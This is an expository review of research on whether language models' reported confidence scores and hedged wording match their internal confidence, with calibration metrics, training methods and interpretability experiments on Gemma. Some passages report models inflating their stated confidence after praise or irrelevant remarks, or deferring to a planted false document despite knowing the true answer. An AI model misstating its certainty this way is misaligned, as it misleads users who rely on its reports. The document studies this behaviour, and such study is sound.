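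These three studies judged confidence scores mainly by whether the answers were correct. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores with the probability of the chosen answer. A separate prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" and asked the model to choose one of six confidence categories, from "very certain" to "very uncertain". For GPT-4, the rank correlation between reported confidence and answer probability ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 across five sets of questions. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.40 for a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, and was about zero for the original GPT-3.

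### Thirty models and three tests

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. The classification tasks included MMLU and tests of grammar, paraphrase and reasoning about time, so only part of the evidence concerns factual knowledge.

On the classification tasks, the researchers measured association, closeness and calibration. Association is the correlation between reported and internal confidence across individual questions. Closeness is the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE) of the reported scores and doesn't involve the output probabilities.

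The average correlation within a setting, meaning one model on one task with one prompt, was 0.135. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the scores. The table compares base and tuned models:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Association (higher is better) | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of reported scores (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.287 |

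Tuned models' reported confidence scores were further from their own output probabilities and further from the truth, and both differences are statistically significant. The difference in association could be due to chance.

Correlations were somewhat higher for free-form factual questions than for classification. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the average reported score with semantic entropy, reversing the sign of the entropy so that higher means more confident. On TriviaQA, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 for ten tuned models and from −0.03 to 0.36 for their base versions. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, most were close to zero. Averaging five scores removes some noise, which may partly explain the higher correlations on TriviaQA.

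### Why the averages agree better than the answers

Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.48, which they calculated by averaging internal and reported confidence within each setting and then correlating the averages. This doesn't conflict with the figure of 0.135, because it measures whether settings with high internal confidence also have high reported confidence, not whether a model's scores distinguish one question from another.

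Suppose a base model averages 0.6 on both reported confidence and output probability, and a tuned model averages 0.9 on both, but each model assigns its scores to individual questions at random. The averages correlate perfectly across the two models, but the correlation within each model is zero. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the correlation within a model.

Something like this happened in the real data. Tuned models tended to be high on both measures, so mixing them with base models produced much of the pooled correlation. The correlation fell to 0.26 among base models and to −0.005 among tuned models. The tuned models' probabilities were often close to 1 and their scores close to the top of the scale, so settings differed too little to show much correlation. Individual answers still varied a little, which is why the association within settings could be 0.172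 when the pooled one was nearly zero.

The same rise in confidence helps explain why tuned models had a larger expected calibration error (ECE). They gave their chosen answers an average probability of 0.875, compared with less than 0.6 for base models, and their reported scores were often higher too, but they weren't more accurate on these tasks.

Association tended to rise with model size in base models, but it stayed flat or fell in tuned models. Newer versions didn't reliably have higher association, which fell from 0.34 in Qwen 2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.23 to 0.71 points on the ten-point scale.

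### What crowded scores lose

A small invented example shows why the spread matters. A model answers six questions and gets three right:

| Answer | Correct? | Internal confidence | Crowded score | Spread-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 0.85 | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | No | 0.75 | 95% | 96% |
| 4 | Yes | 0.65 | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | No | 0.55 | 95% | 92% |
| 6 | No | 0.45 | 95% | 90% |

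The crowded scores can't rank the answers, so their AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. The spread-out scores preserve the order of the internal confidence and have a correlation of exactly 1 with it. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so their AUROC is 0.89. Both sets of scores average 95%, but only half the answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.45 for both sets when all six answers are in one bin.

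The confidence scores that models report can cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B reported only eight different scores on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify text as positive or negative. More than half of the scores were exactly 95%. Having so few values limits where someone can set a cut-off for discarding low-confidence answers. Discarding the least confident 23.6% leaves the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% would mean discarding at least 39.7%, because there is no cut-off in between.

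Merdjanovska and colleagues spread the scores out by using the probabilities of the digits. Instead of taking "95" at face value, they compute

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

For instance, if the model was 70% likely to write 9 as the first digit and 30% likely to write 8, and certain to follow it with 5, the score becomes 92, the weighted average of 95 and 85. On SST-2 this produced 630 different values, and reaching 98% accuracy now required discarding 28.1% of answers. Across four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

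Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they looked for properties that predict how well reported confidence agrees with internal confidence. In settings where the reported scores varied more, they were more strongly associated with internal confidence but also further from it. These are correlations between settings, so they don't prove that making a model vary its scores would cause either change.

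Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking answers. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by a three-level confidence rating raised accuracy to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 instead raised it to 78.3%.

### Prompts can raise the score without adding information

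Zhang and colleagues placed short remarks before the questions to see whether a user's attitude affects the scores. They tested three models on all eight classification tasks:

| Added text | Average score (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| An irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
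| An instruction to match the softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised the reported scores most, but telling the models that their earlier answers were wrong also raised them, as did a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three weakened the link between the scores and internal confidence. Instructing the models to match their scores to their output probabilities made no significant difference, which suggests that they can't directly access these probabilities when asked.

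Longer conversations can have a similar effect. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models hints that contained no useful information and found that their reported confidence could still rise as the conversation went on.

The scores in the prompt's worked examples also affect the results, so two studies of the same model could reach different conclusions if their example scores differ. When both examples had the same score, the models' reported scores bunched together and association fell. A very high example score pushed most reported scores to between 8 and 10. Zhang and colleagues got a good balance of accuracy and association with example scores that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6.

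Asking models for a confidence score had little effect on their answers. Accuracy was the same with or without the request. In base models, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.62 without the request and 0.57 or 0.60 with it, depending on the prompt. Tuned models showed no significant change.

The language of the question can also widen the gap. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 for reported confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. The two errors were about equal in English. Reported confidence was worse than token probabilities at ranking answers in both English and the African languages.

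### Training a model to report its confidence

If a model's repeated answers reveal its uncertainty, the model might learn to report that uncertainty in a single reply. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* and preregistered the plan, including the results that would count as failure.

Before training, the model answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly. It reported close to maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its reported scores had an AUROC of 0.554. The uncertainty in its first-token probabilities predicted correctness much better, with an AUROC of 0.701, so the model had information about correctness that its reported scores didn't convey.

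Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and counted the correct ones. The count determined the score the model should learn to report, from 5% for none correct to 95% for ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct.

That filter ruined the experiment by removing the 893 questions that could have taught the model when to report low confidence. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had high target scores, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time. After training, the AUROC was 0.509 and accuracy had dropped to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, the result was negative and the project should stop.

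In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled scores reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the match between scores and answers rather than from practice with the format.

The repaired model reported 5% confidence for 494 questions and 95% for 498, instead of learning a graded scale. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it reported 5% and 77.1% of the time when it reported 95%, so both scores were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. This happened because the model had got either none or all ten samples right on 84.6% of the questions in the training data. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. It fell by almost the same amount with the filter, so the false answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop.

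Cacioli describes the method as compressing the model's self-consistency, and compares the repaired scores with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples. But counting the correct samples requires the answer key, so a model could not reach 0.999 from its samples alone. The experiment used one small model and one training run. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC of the scores rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

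Other researchers have trained scores directly on whether answers are correct. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, penalize a model by the squared difference between its score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability η of being correct, the expected penalty for reporting a confidence *c* is

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported confidence *c* equals η, the probability that the answer is right, so the model doesn't need to be given a target score. For an answer that is right two times in three, reporting 67% has an expected penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for reporting 100%. Li and colleagues apply the penalty to every score the model might write, weighting each by its probability.

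Researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar benefit from calibration training, which moved most errors from high to low reported confidence.

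This training can therefore make reported scores much better calibrated, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the output probabilities, because it rewards agreement with the truth. If a model's probabilities are overconfident, training should move the reported scores away from them as it improves calibration.

### Self-ratings carry a faint signal that written reasoning does not

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning or its self-rated confidence is the better guide to how sure it is. The study gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, along with documents that stated a wrong answer. The models wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

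In 71 cases, a model accepted a document's answer to an obscure question under one prompt and rejected it under another. One prompt presented the document after the model had an answer on record, and the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The model's reasoning under the two prompts had an average similarity of 0.784 in these cases, on a measure where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

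In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked twice for Tsutomu Seki's occupation, each time with a document that said he was a politician. Both times the model recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but it went along with the document in only one of the two answers.

The self-ratings did slightly better. On obscure questions, they were higher when the model had answered correctly before seeing any document, with a correlation of 0.134. Models also tended to follow the document more often when their rating was low. Among these questions, the ratings had no such relationship with fame, so they reflected something about the particular fact. Zhang and colleagues' average is also close to 0.134, but it measures agreement with output probabilities, which Jeripity Venkata didn't record.

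GPT-4o was an exception on reasoning, because its text changed noticeably when its answer did, from definite facts to statements that it didn't know, though this finding rests on 12 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the widest range of confidence ratings, but its ratings had almost no correlation with its decisions across all prompts combined, because it often followed the document and reported high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge.

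The comparison may underestimate the signal in written reasoning. Before measuring similarity, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be the ones that show the reasons for a decision. Two long passages can also be nearly identical except for the one sentence that determines the decision. The rating scale was also coarse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose 5 in 91% of cases. The evidence that the ratings contain a weak signal is stronger than the evidence that the reasoning contains none.

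### Are output probabilities the right standard?

A mismatch between a score and a probability doesn't show which one is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the tuned models' output probabilities had an ECE of 0.286, about the same as that of their reported scores. Tian and colleagues found that reported scores were often closer to the truth than sampled frequencies, and in those cases making the scores match the frequencies would have made them worse. Xiong and colleagues found that probability-based methods were better at identifying errors, but their AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.522 for reported confidence.

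The result can also depend on how internal confidence is measured. With Qwen 2.5 14B, Zhang and colleagues found a positive correlation between reported confidence and the probability of the chosen option in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. When they instead used the entropy over all the options, with its sign reversed, the correlation was usually weaker and often negative. For this comparison they also averaged the confidence scores the model reported for every option, so the entropy may not be the only reason for the difference.

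*Not One Belief* (2026) argues that a model's confidence in a conversation is not a single quantity that a better measure could capture. In its tests with short factual answers, four common measures of confidence responded to different parts of the same user message.

This objection weakens any claim that a model misreports what it "really" believes, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. A score that is the same for nearly every answer can't help find errors, whatever it is compared with, and a score that rises after irrelevant remarks isn't tracking the evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking scores against known answers to the same kind of question before relying on them. Where the output probabilities are available, they suggest treating a high score on a low-probability answer as a reason to sample again or withhold the answer.

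## Does the wording of an answer show how sure the model is?

The wording of an answer usually doesn't show how sure the model is. Unless the prompt asks for hedging, models state nearly all their answers without it, including answers that change from one sample to the next. When asked to hedge, they do, but the hedges often don't match their internal confidence. Special training has brought expressed certainty much closer to internal confidence, although the standard score for this can overstate the match.

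### Comparing words with repeated samples

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define a score for faithful calibration in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They treat a response as a list of assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1.

The first number is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the assertion after seeing only the response. "I'm almost sure it was 1961" is more decisive than "it might have been 1961". The second is the model's internal confidence. To measure it, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and subtract from 1 the share of answers that contradict the assertion. The faithfulness of a response with *n* assertions is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

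$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a user asks about Canberra, and the model replies: "Canberra might be the capital of Australia. It was founded in 1908."

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Contradicting samples | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | 0.5 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| It was founded in 1908 | 1.0 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

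The model hedged the first assertion too much and the second too little. The average gap is 0.55, so the faithfulness is 0.45. Comparing averages would have hidden these gaps, because the average decisiveness (0.75) is close to the average confidence (0.70). The city was founded in 1913, but the score would be the same if 1908 were right.

Yona and colleagues measure a model's confidence by counting contradictions between its answers, because models often add detail. If a model is asked where Barack Obama was born, semantic entropy would put "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" in different clusters, but the two answers don't contradict each other, so the measured confidence stays high.

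### Why the average runs over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness favors confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. Such a model would score 0.95 if its average confidence were 0.95.

Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten bin scores, so the few low-confidence answers count as much as the many high-confidence ones. A model that never hedges scores about 0.95 in the top bin, about 0.05 in the bottom bin, and 0.5 overall, so 0.5 is the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

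However, a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the wording follows confidence. Yona and colleagues write that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5, but this is true only if the model jumps between the two extremes. Other kinds of uninformative wording score higher under the same formula:

| How the model words every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully certain | 0.50 |
| Fully certain or fully uncertain, by coin toss | 0.50 |
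| A random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always half certain | 0.75 |

A model that called every answer a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75, even though readers would learn nothing from its hedges. It is therefore also important to check the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

### Asking models to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, and on Natural Questions, which contains real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Hedging was often warranted, since even the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8.

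An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also included examples. All other scores stayed below 0.6. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. Asking a model to hedge could also change its answer. In one example, a model first said without hedging that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, but when asked to hedge, it named Alex van Warmerdam as the probable writer.

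*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar results in 16 models on ten datasets, which included mathematics and science as well as factual recall. The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. No one wording worked best for every model. The correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence across prompts and datasets was statistically significant in only two of the 16 models.

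Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write more elaborate system prompts. The prompts described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and included examples of hedges. They raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

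On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with the full prompts. Prompts that offered hedges but didn't mention self-awareness reached 0.68 to 0.69, so the hedges produced most of the gain. The model would also score 0.75 if it sounded half certain about everything, and the score alone can't rule that out.

### Do models have their own meaning for "probably"?

A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. If it said "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 0.9, a reader could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. They then measured how far the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge was from that average.

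The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different one. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned what "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would often misjudge it in answers to another.

A small error doesn't always mean that a model's wording shows how sure it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its hedges all corresponded to nearly the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges was only 8% of the average. If the average were 0.8, the standard deviation would be about 0.06, too little to distinguish strong answers from weak ones.

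For most models, the presence of a hedge is somewhat informative, but the choice of hedge gives little information. The rank correlation between datasets for the order of the hedges was at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models, but this calculation treated the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Removing that marker lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B.

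The researchers also gave four of the models a MetaFaith-style prompt, which made the hedges less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread between hedges fell from 29% of their average to 13%. Such prompts may therefore raise cMFG without making the meanings of different hedges more distinct.

### Reasoning models hesitate more, but not more faithfully

A model that reasons at length before answering can express doubt at many points. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined whether these expressions match the model's internal confidence. They tested five reasoning models and two ordinary ones for comparison. The five datasets covered competition mathematics, graduate-level questions, expert questions from many fields, legal reasoning and multi-step reasoning problems, so only part of the evidence concerns factual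 recall.

Comparing complete runs doesn't work well here, because two runs may take different steps to the same answer. The researchers therefore split each chain of reasoning at its blank lines and estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways:

| Estimator | How it scores a step |
|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) | Averages the probabilities of the step's tokens, using hidden states to pick those linked to the previous step, then blends the result with the score so far |
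| DeepConf | Measures how far the most probable token stands out from its closest rivals |
| Sampling consistency | Restarts the model just before the step ten times and counts the continuations that are consistent with it |

The three estimators often gave different confidence estimates for the same text. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling consistency. The choice of estimator could even change whether a model's wording counted as too decisive or too cautious. On the mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.83, which is too high compared with RCC (0.76) and sampling consistency (0.73) but too low compared with DeepConf (0.91).

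Part of the disagreement comes from arbitrary scales. DeepConf takes the average negative log-probability of the five most probable tokens, divides it by 8 and caps the result at 1. If the top token has a probability of 96% and the next four have 1% each, the score is only 0.46. A score of 0.46 need not correspond to a sentence that readers would consider 46% likely. The correlations are more informative than the gaps because they don't depend on a shared scale.

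The estimators also measure different things. A model can be sure how to finish a sentence but unsure whether to take that step. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal for their words to express.

#### A revised score

Reasoning models' confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten cMFG bins empty. If empty bins count as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence is always between 0.6 and 1 fills only four bins and scores about 0.4. Gani and colleagues therefore use a revised score, cMFG\*, which averages only over the range of confidence a model shows.

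Empty bins may also explain the low scores that Liu and colleagues reported in *MetaFaith*, where a method designed to make confidence match accuracy lowered cMFG on PopQA to between 0.10 and 0.13. If each answer contains one assertion and all ten bins are filled, cMFG can't go below 0.2, however unfaithful the wording. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that better calibration makes wording less faithful.

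The revised score has its own drawback, because 0.5 is no longer a fixed baseline. A model that never hedges scores 0.8 if its confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1. The two main reasoning models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the estimator, but this doesn't show they are more faithful than the ordinary models in earlier studies.

#### The effect of reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with confidence measured by RCC:

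| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning training | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with reasoning training | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After the training, the models questioned and corrected themselves more, but their internal confidence didn't fall. They had apparently picked up a hesitant style.

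The harm may be smaller than the fall in cMFG\* suggests. The original Qwen model was nearly always confident and decisive, so it could score well without adjusting its wording to its confidence. The decisiveness score also treats questions as doubt. One example in the scoring prompt consists of two questions and has a decisiveness of 0.011. By that standard, a step such as "What if *x* is negative?" would count as extreme uncertainty, although it asserts nothing. Still, nothing in these results suggests that reasoning training makes wording more faithful.

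Prompting didn't help either. A MetaFaith prompt made the two main reasoning models more accurate on average but left their cMFG\* almost unchanged.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

Training has produced much larger gains than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first taught models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. They then used reinforcement learning to reward scores that matched the agreement among samples, along with correct answers, calibration and the right format.

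Their main addition was to reward the model for judging its own performance accurately. After each response, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If the prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the measured share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several responses to the same question and strengthens those with above-average rewards. When a response has above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of the scores in a response are faithful. If the model predicted 60%, *Z* is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicted 0%, the multiplier is 1.36.

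Finally, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces the scores with suitable hedges. The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets:

| Average cMFG\* | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (scores) | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback (scores) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
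| Metacognitive feedback (rewritten in words) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, all with a MetaFaith prompt. Accuracy rose after training, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

The feedback helped most with new kinds of question. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset used in training, but only 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection. With the feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets.

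The gain over the original Llama model is less certain than it looks, because the table may compare two different measures. The original model's ten scores are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older cMFG. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning should not have this problem. Liu and colleagues also plotted expressed confidence against internal confidence on PopQA. The two stayed close in the trained models even at low confidence, where the original models did badly. This plot is better evidence than an average score. However, the trained models supply only the confidence numbers, and another model chooses the words that express them.

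### Can a model judge how certain a sentence sounds?

Most of these studies use a language model to score decisiveness, so errors by this judge could make wording look less faithful than it is. To check for this, *MetaFaith* inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with people's survey ratings of those hedges. The correlation was 0.67 for its own judge, but only 0.21 for the method used by Yona and colleagues. Gani and colleagues later reached 0.88 on short answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.63 on longer texts.

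An unreliable judge weakens the measured correlation between wording and confidence. If a model's wording followed its confidence perfectly, the measured correlation would be only about 0.67 with a judge that agreed with people at 0.67. With a judge at 0.21, the same wording would look almost unrelated to confidence. The weak correlations that Yona and colleagues found are therefore not strong evidence on their own that wording fails to follow confidence.

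This objection applies less to the study of uncertainty markers, because its main measures don't depend on anyone's judgment of how certain "probably" sounds. The study used a language model only to find the hedges and to check whether samples contradicted each other, and it still found that most models' hedges were hard to tell apart.

Measurements of internal confidence can be flawed too. Liu and colleagues generated the comparison answers for *MetaFaith* with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing answers at random. A model that says "Canberra" 95% of the time could have several other cities among its 20 most probable answers, and each would count as much as "Canberra". The share of answers that agree would then be a poor estimate of how often the model gives the same answer.

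### Faithful wording can still be wrong

Like semantic entropy, faithfulness scores based on repeated samples miss errors that a model makes every time. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. A faithful answer would state these falsehoods without hedging. Hedging would help users but misrepresent the model's internal confidence.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* accepts this limit. It calls such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. It argues for faithful hedging because withholding doubtful answers would also withhold many correct ones. In its simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding answers would mean losing 52% of the correct ones. With hedging, users would still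 get those answers, along with a warning.

The paper also proposes redefining a hallucination as an error stated without appropriate qualification, so the term depends on what counts as appropriate. If the wording only has to match the model's confidence, a false claim that the model always repeats is not a hallucination, even though it misleads the user as much as one would.

How much faithful hedging helps depends on whether consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, stating the 80 consistent ones flatly and hedging the other 20. If 8 of the flat answers and 12 of the hedged ones are wrong, a user who relies only on the flat answers has an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. If 16 of the flat answers and 4 of the hedged ones are wrong, the error rate is 20% in both groups, and the hedges don't help the user.

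## How does a model produce the confidence it reports?

A model appears to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, and to use that evaluation if it is later asked for a confidence score. The evaluation contains information that the answer's token probabilities lack, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. When smaller models rate their chances of answering correctly before they answer, the confidence they report is almost unrelated to an internal signal that predicts their accuracy.

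### When and from what?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) address two questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the most detailed study of this process. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemma models they mainly tested.

Two hypotheses differ on when a model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it from the question and answer only when asked. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result in its hidden states, and retrieves it when asked.

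The second question is whether the score is derived directly from the token probabilities that produced the answer or reflects a separate evaluation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), compares this distinction to the one between recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong.

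In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B first answered TriviaQA questions. A new prompt then showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break, instructions listing ten confidence categories, and "Confidence:". The two tokens that matter most are the newline right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating.

A language model's hidden state at any token depends only on the text up to that token. The newline state therefore can't contain a response to the confidence instructions, which come later. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before the request. (The prompt did open by announcing an answer the model had given earlier, which might itself encourage evaluation, so the result may not apply to every ordinary conversation.)

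### Steering the stored confidence

The researchers first looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to confidence. They averaged the states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't come from a difference between right and wrong answers.

They then added or subtracted this direction at one token and one layer at a time. Both hypotheses predict an effect at the final colon, but only cached retrieval also predicts an effect at the newline, in earlier layers than the effect at the colon.

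Steering at the newline worked best in layers 21–25 of Gemma's 62, and steering at the colon worked best in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the control token, right after the newline. It also failed at the token just before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first word. This suggests that the rating doesn't simply reuse the signal that selected the answer.

### Restoring one state after corrupting the answer

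The next experiment, activation patching, tests whether the newline state is enough to influence the rating when the model can't read its answer. In 200 high-confidence trials, the researchers replaced the numerical inputs for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token in a single layer and measured

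$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the model stores its confidence at the newline, restoring the newline should bring some confidence back. If the model instead computes confidence from the answer at the colon, when it is asked to report it, restoring the newline shouldn't help, because the answer is still corrupted.

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. For example, if confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as expected, because the colon's final state directly determines the rating.

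The partial recovery, 24.3% on average, shows that the newline state can raise the rating even when the answer is corrupted. It doesn't show that the newline normally supplies about a quarter of the model's confidence, or that the model computes the rest when asked for a rating. The corrupted answer still affected all the other positions and may have lowered the rating, and other tokens may hold copies of the information in the newline state. The average could also come from full recovery in about a quarter of the trials and none in the rest.

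Patching also can't show what kind of information the newline holds. It might hold the answer itself, which later tokens then evaluate.

### Removing and swapping the newline state

To test whether the ratings depend on the newline state, the researchers replaced it with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. The ratings should change if the model retrieves a cached confidence, but not if it computes confidence purely just in time.

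The replacement at the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. The same replacement at the colon affected the ratings only after layer 30, and at the control token it had no effect. The newline therefore contributes to the rating, but the rating does not depend on it entirely.

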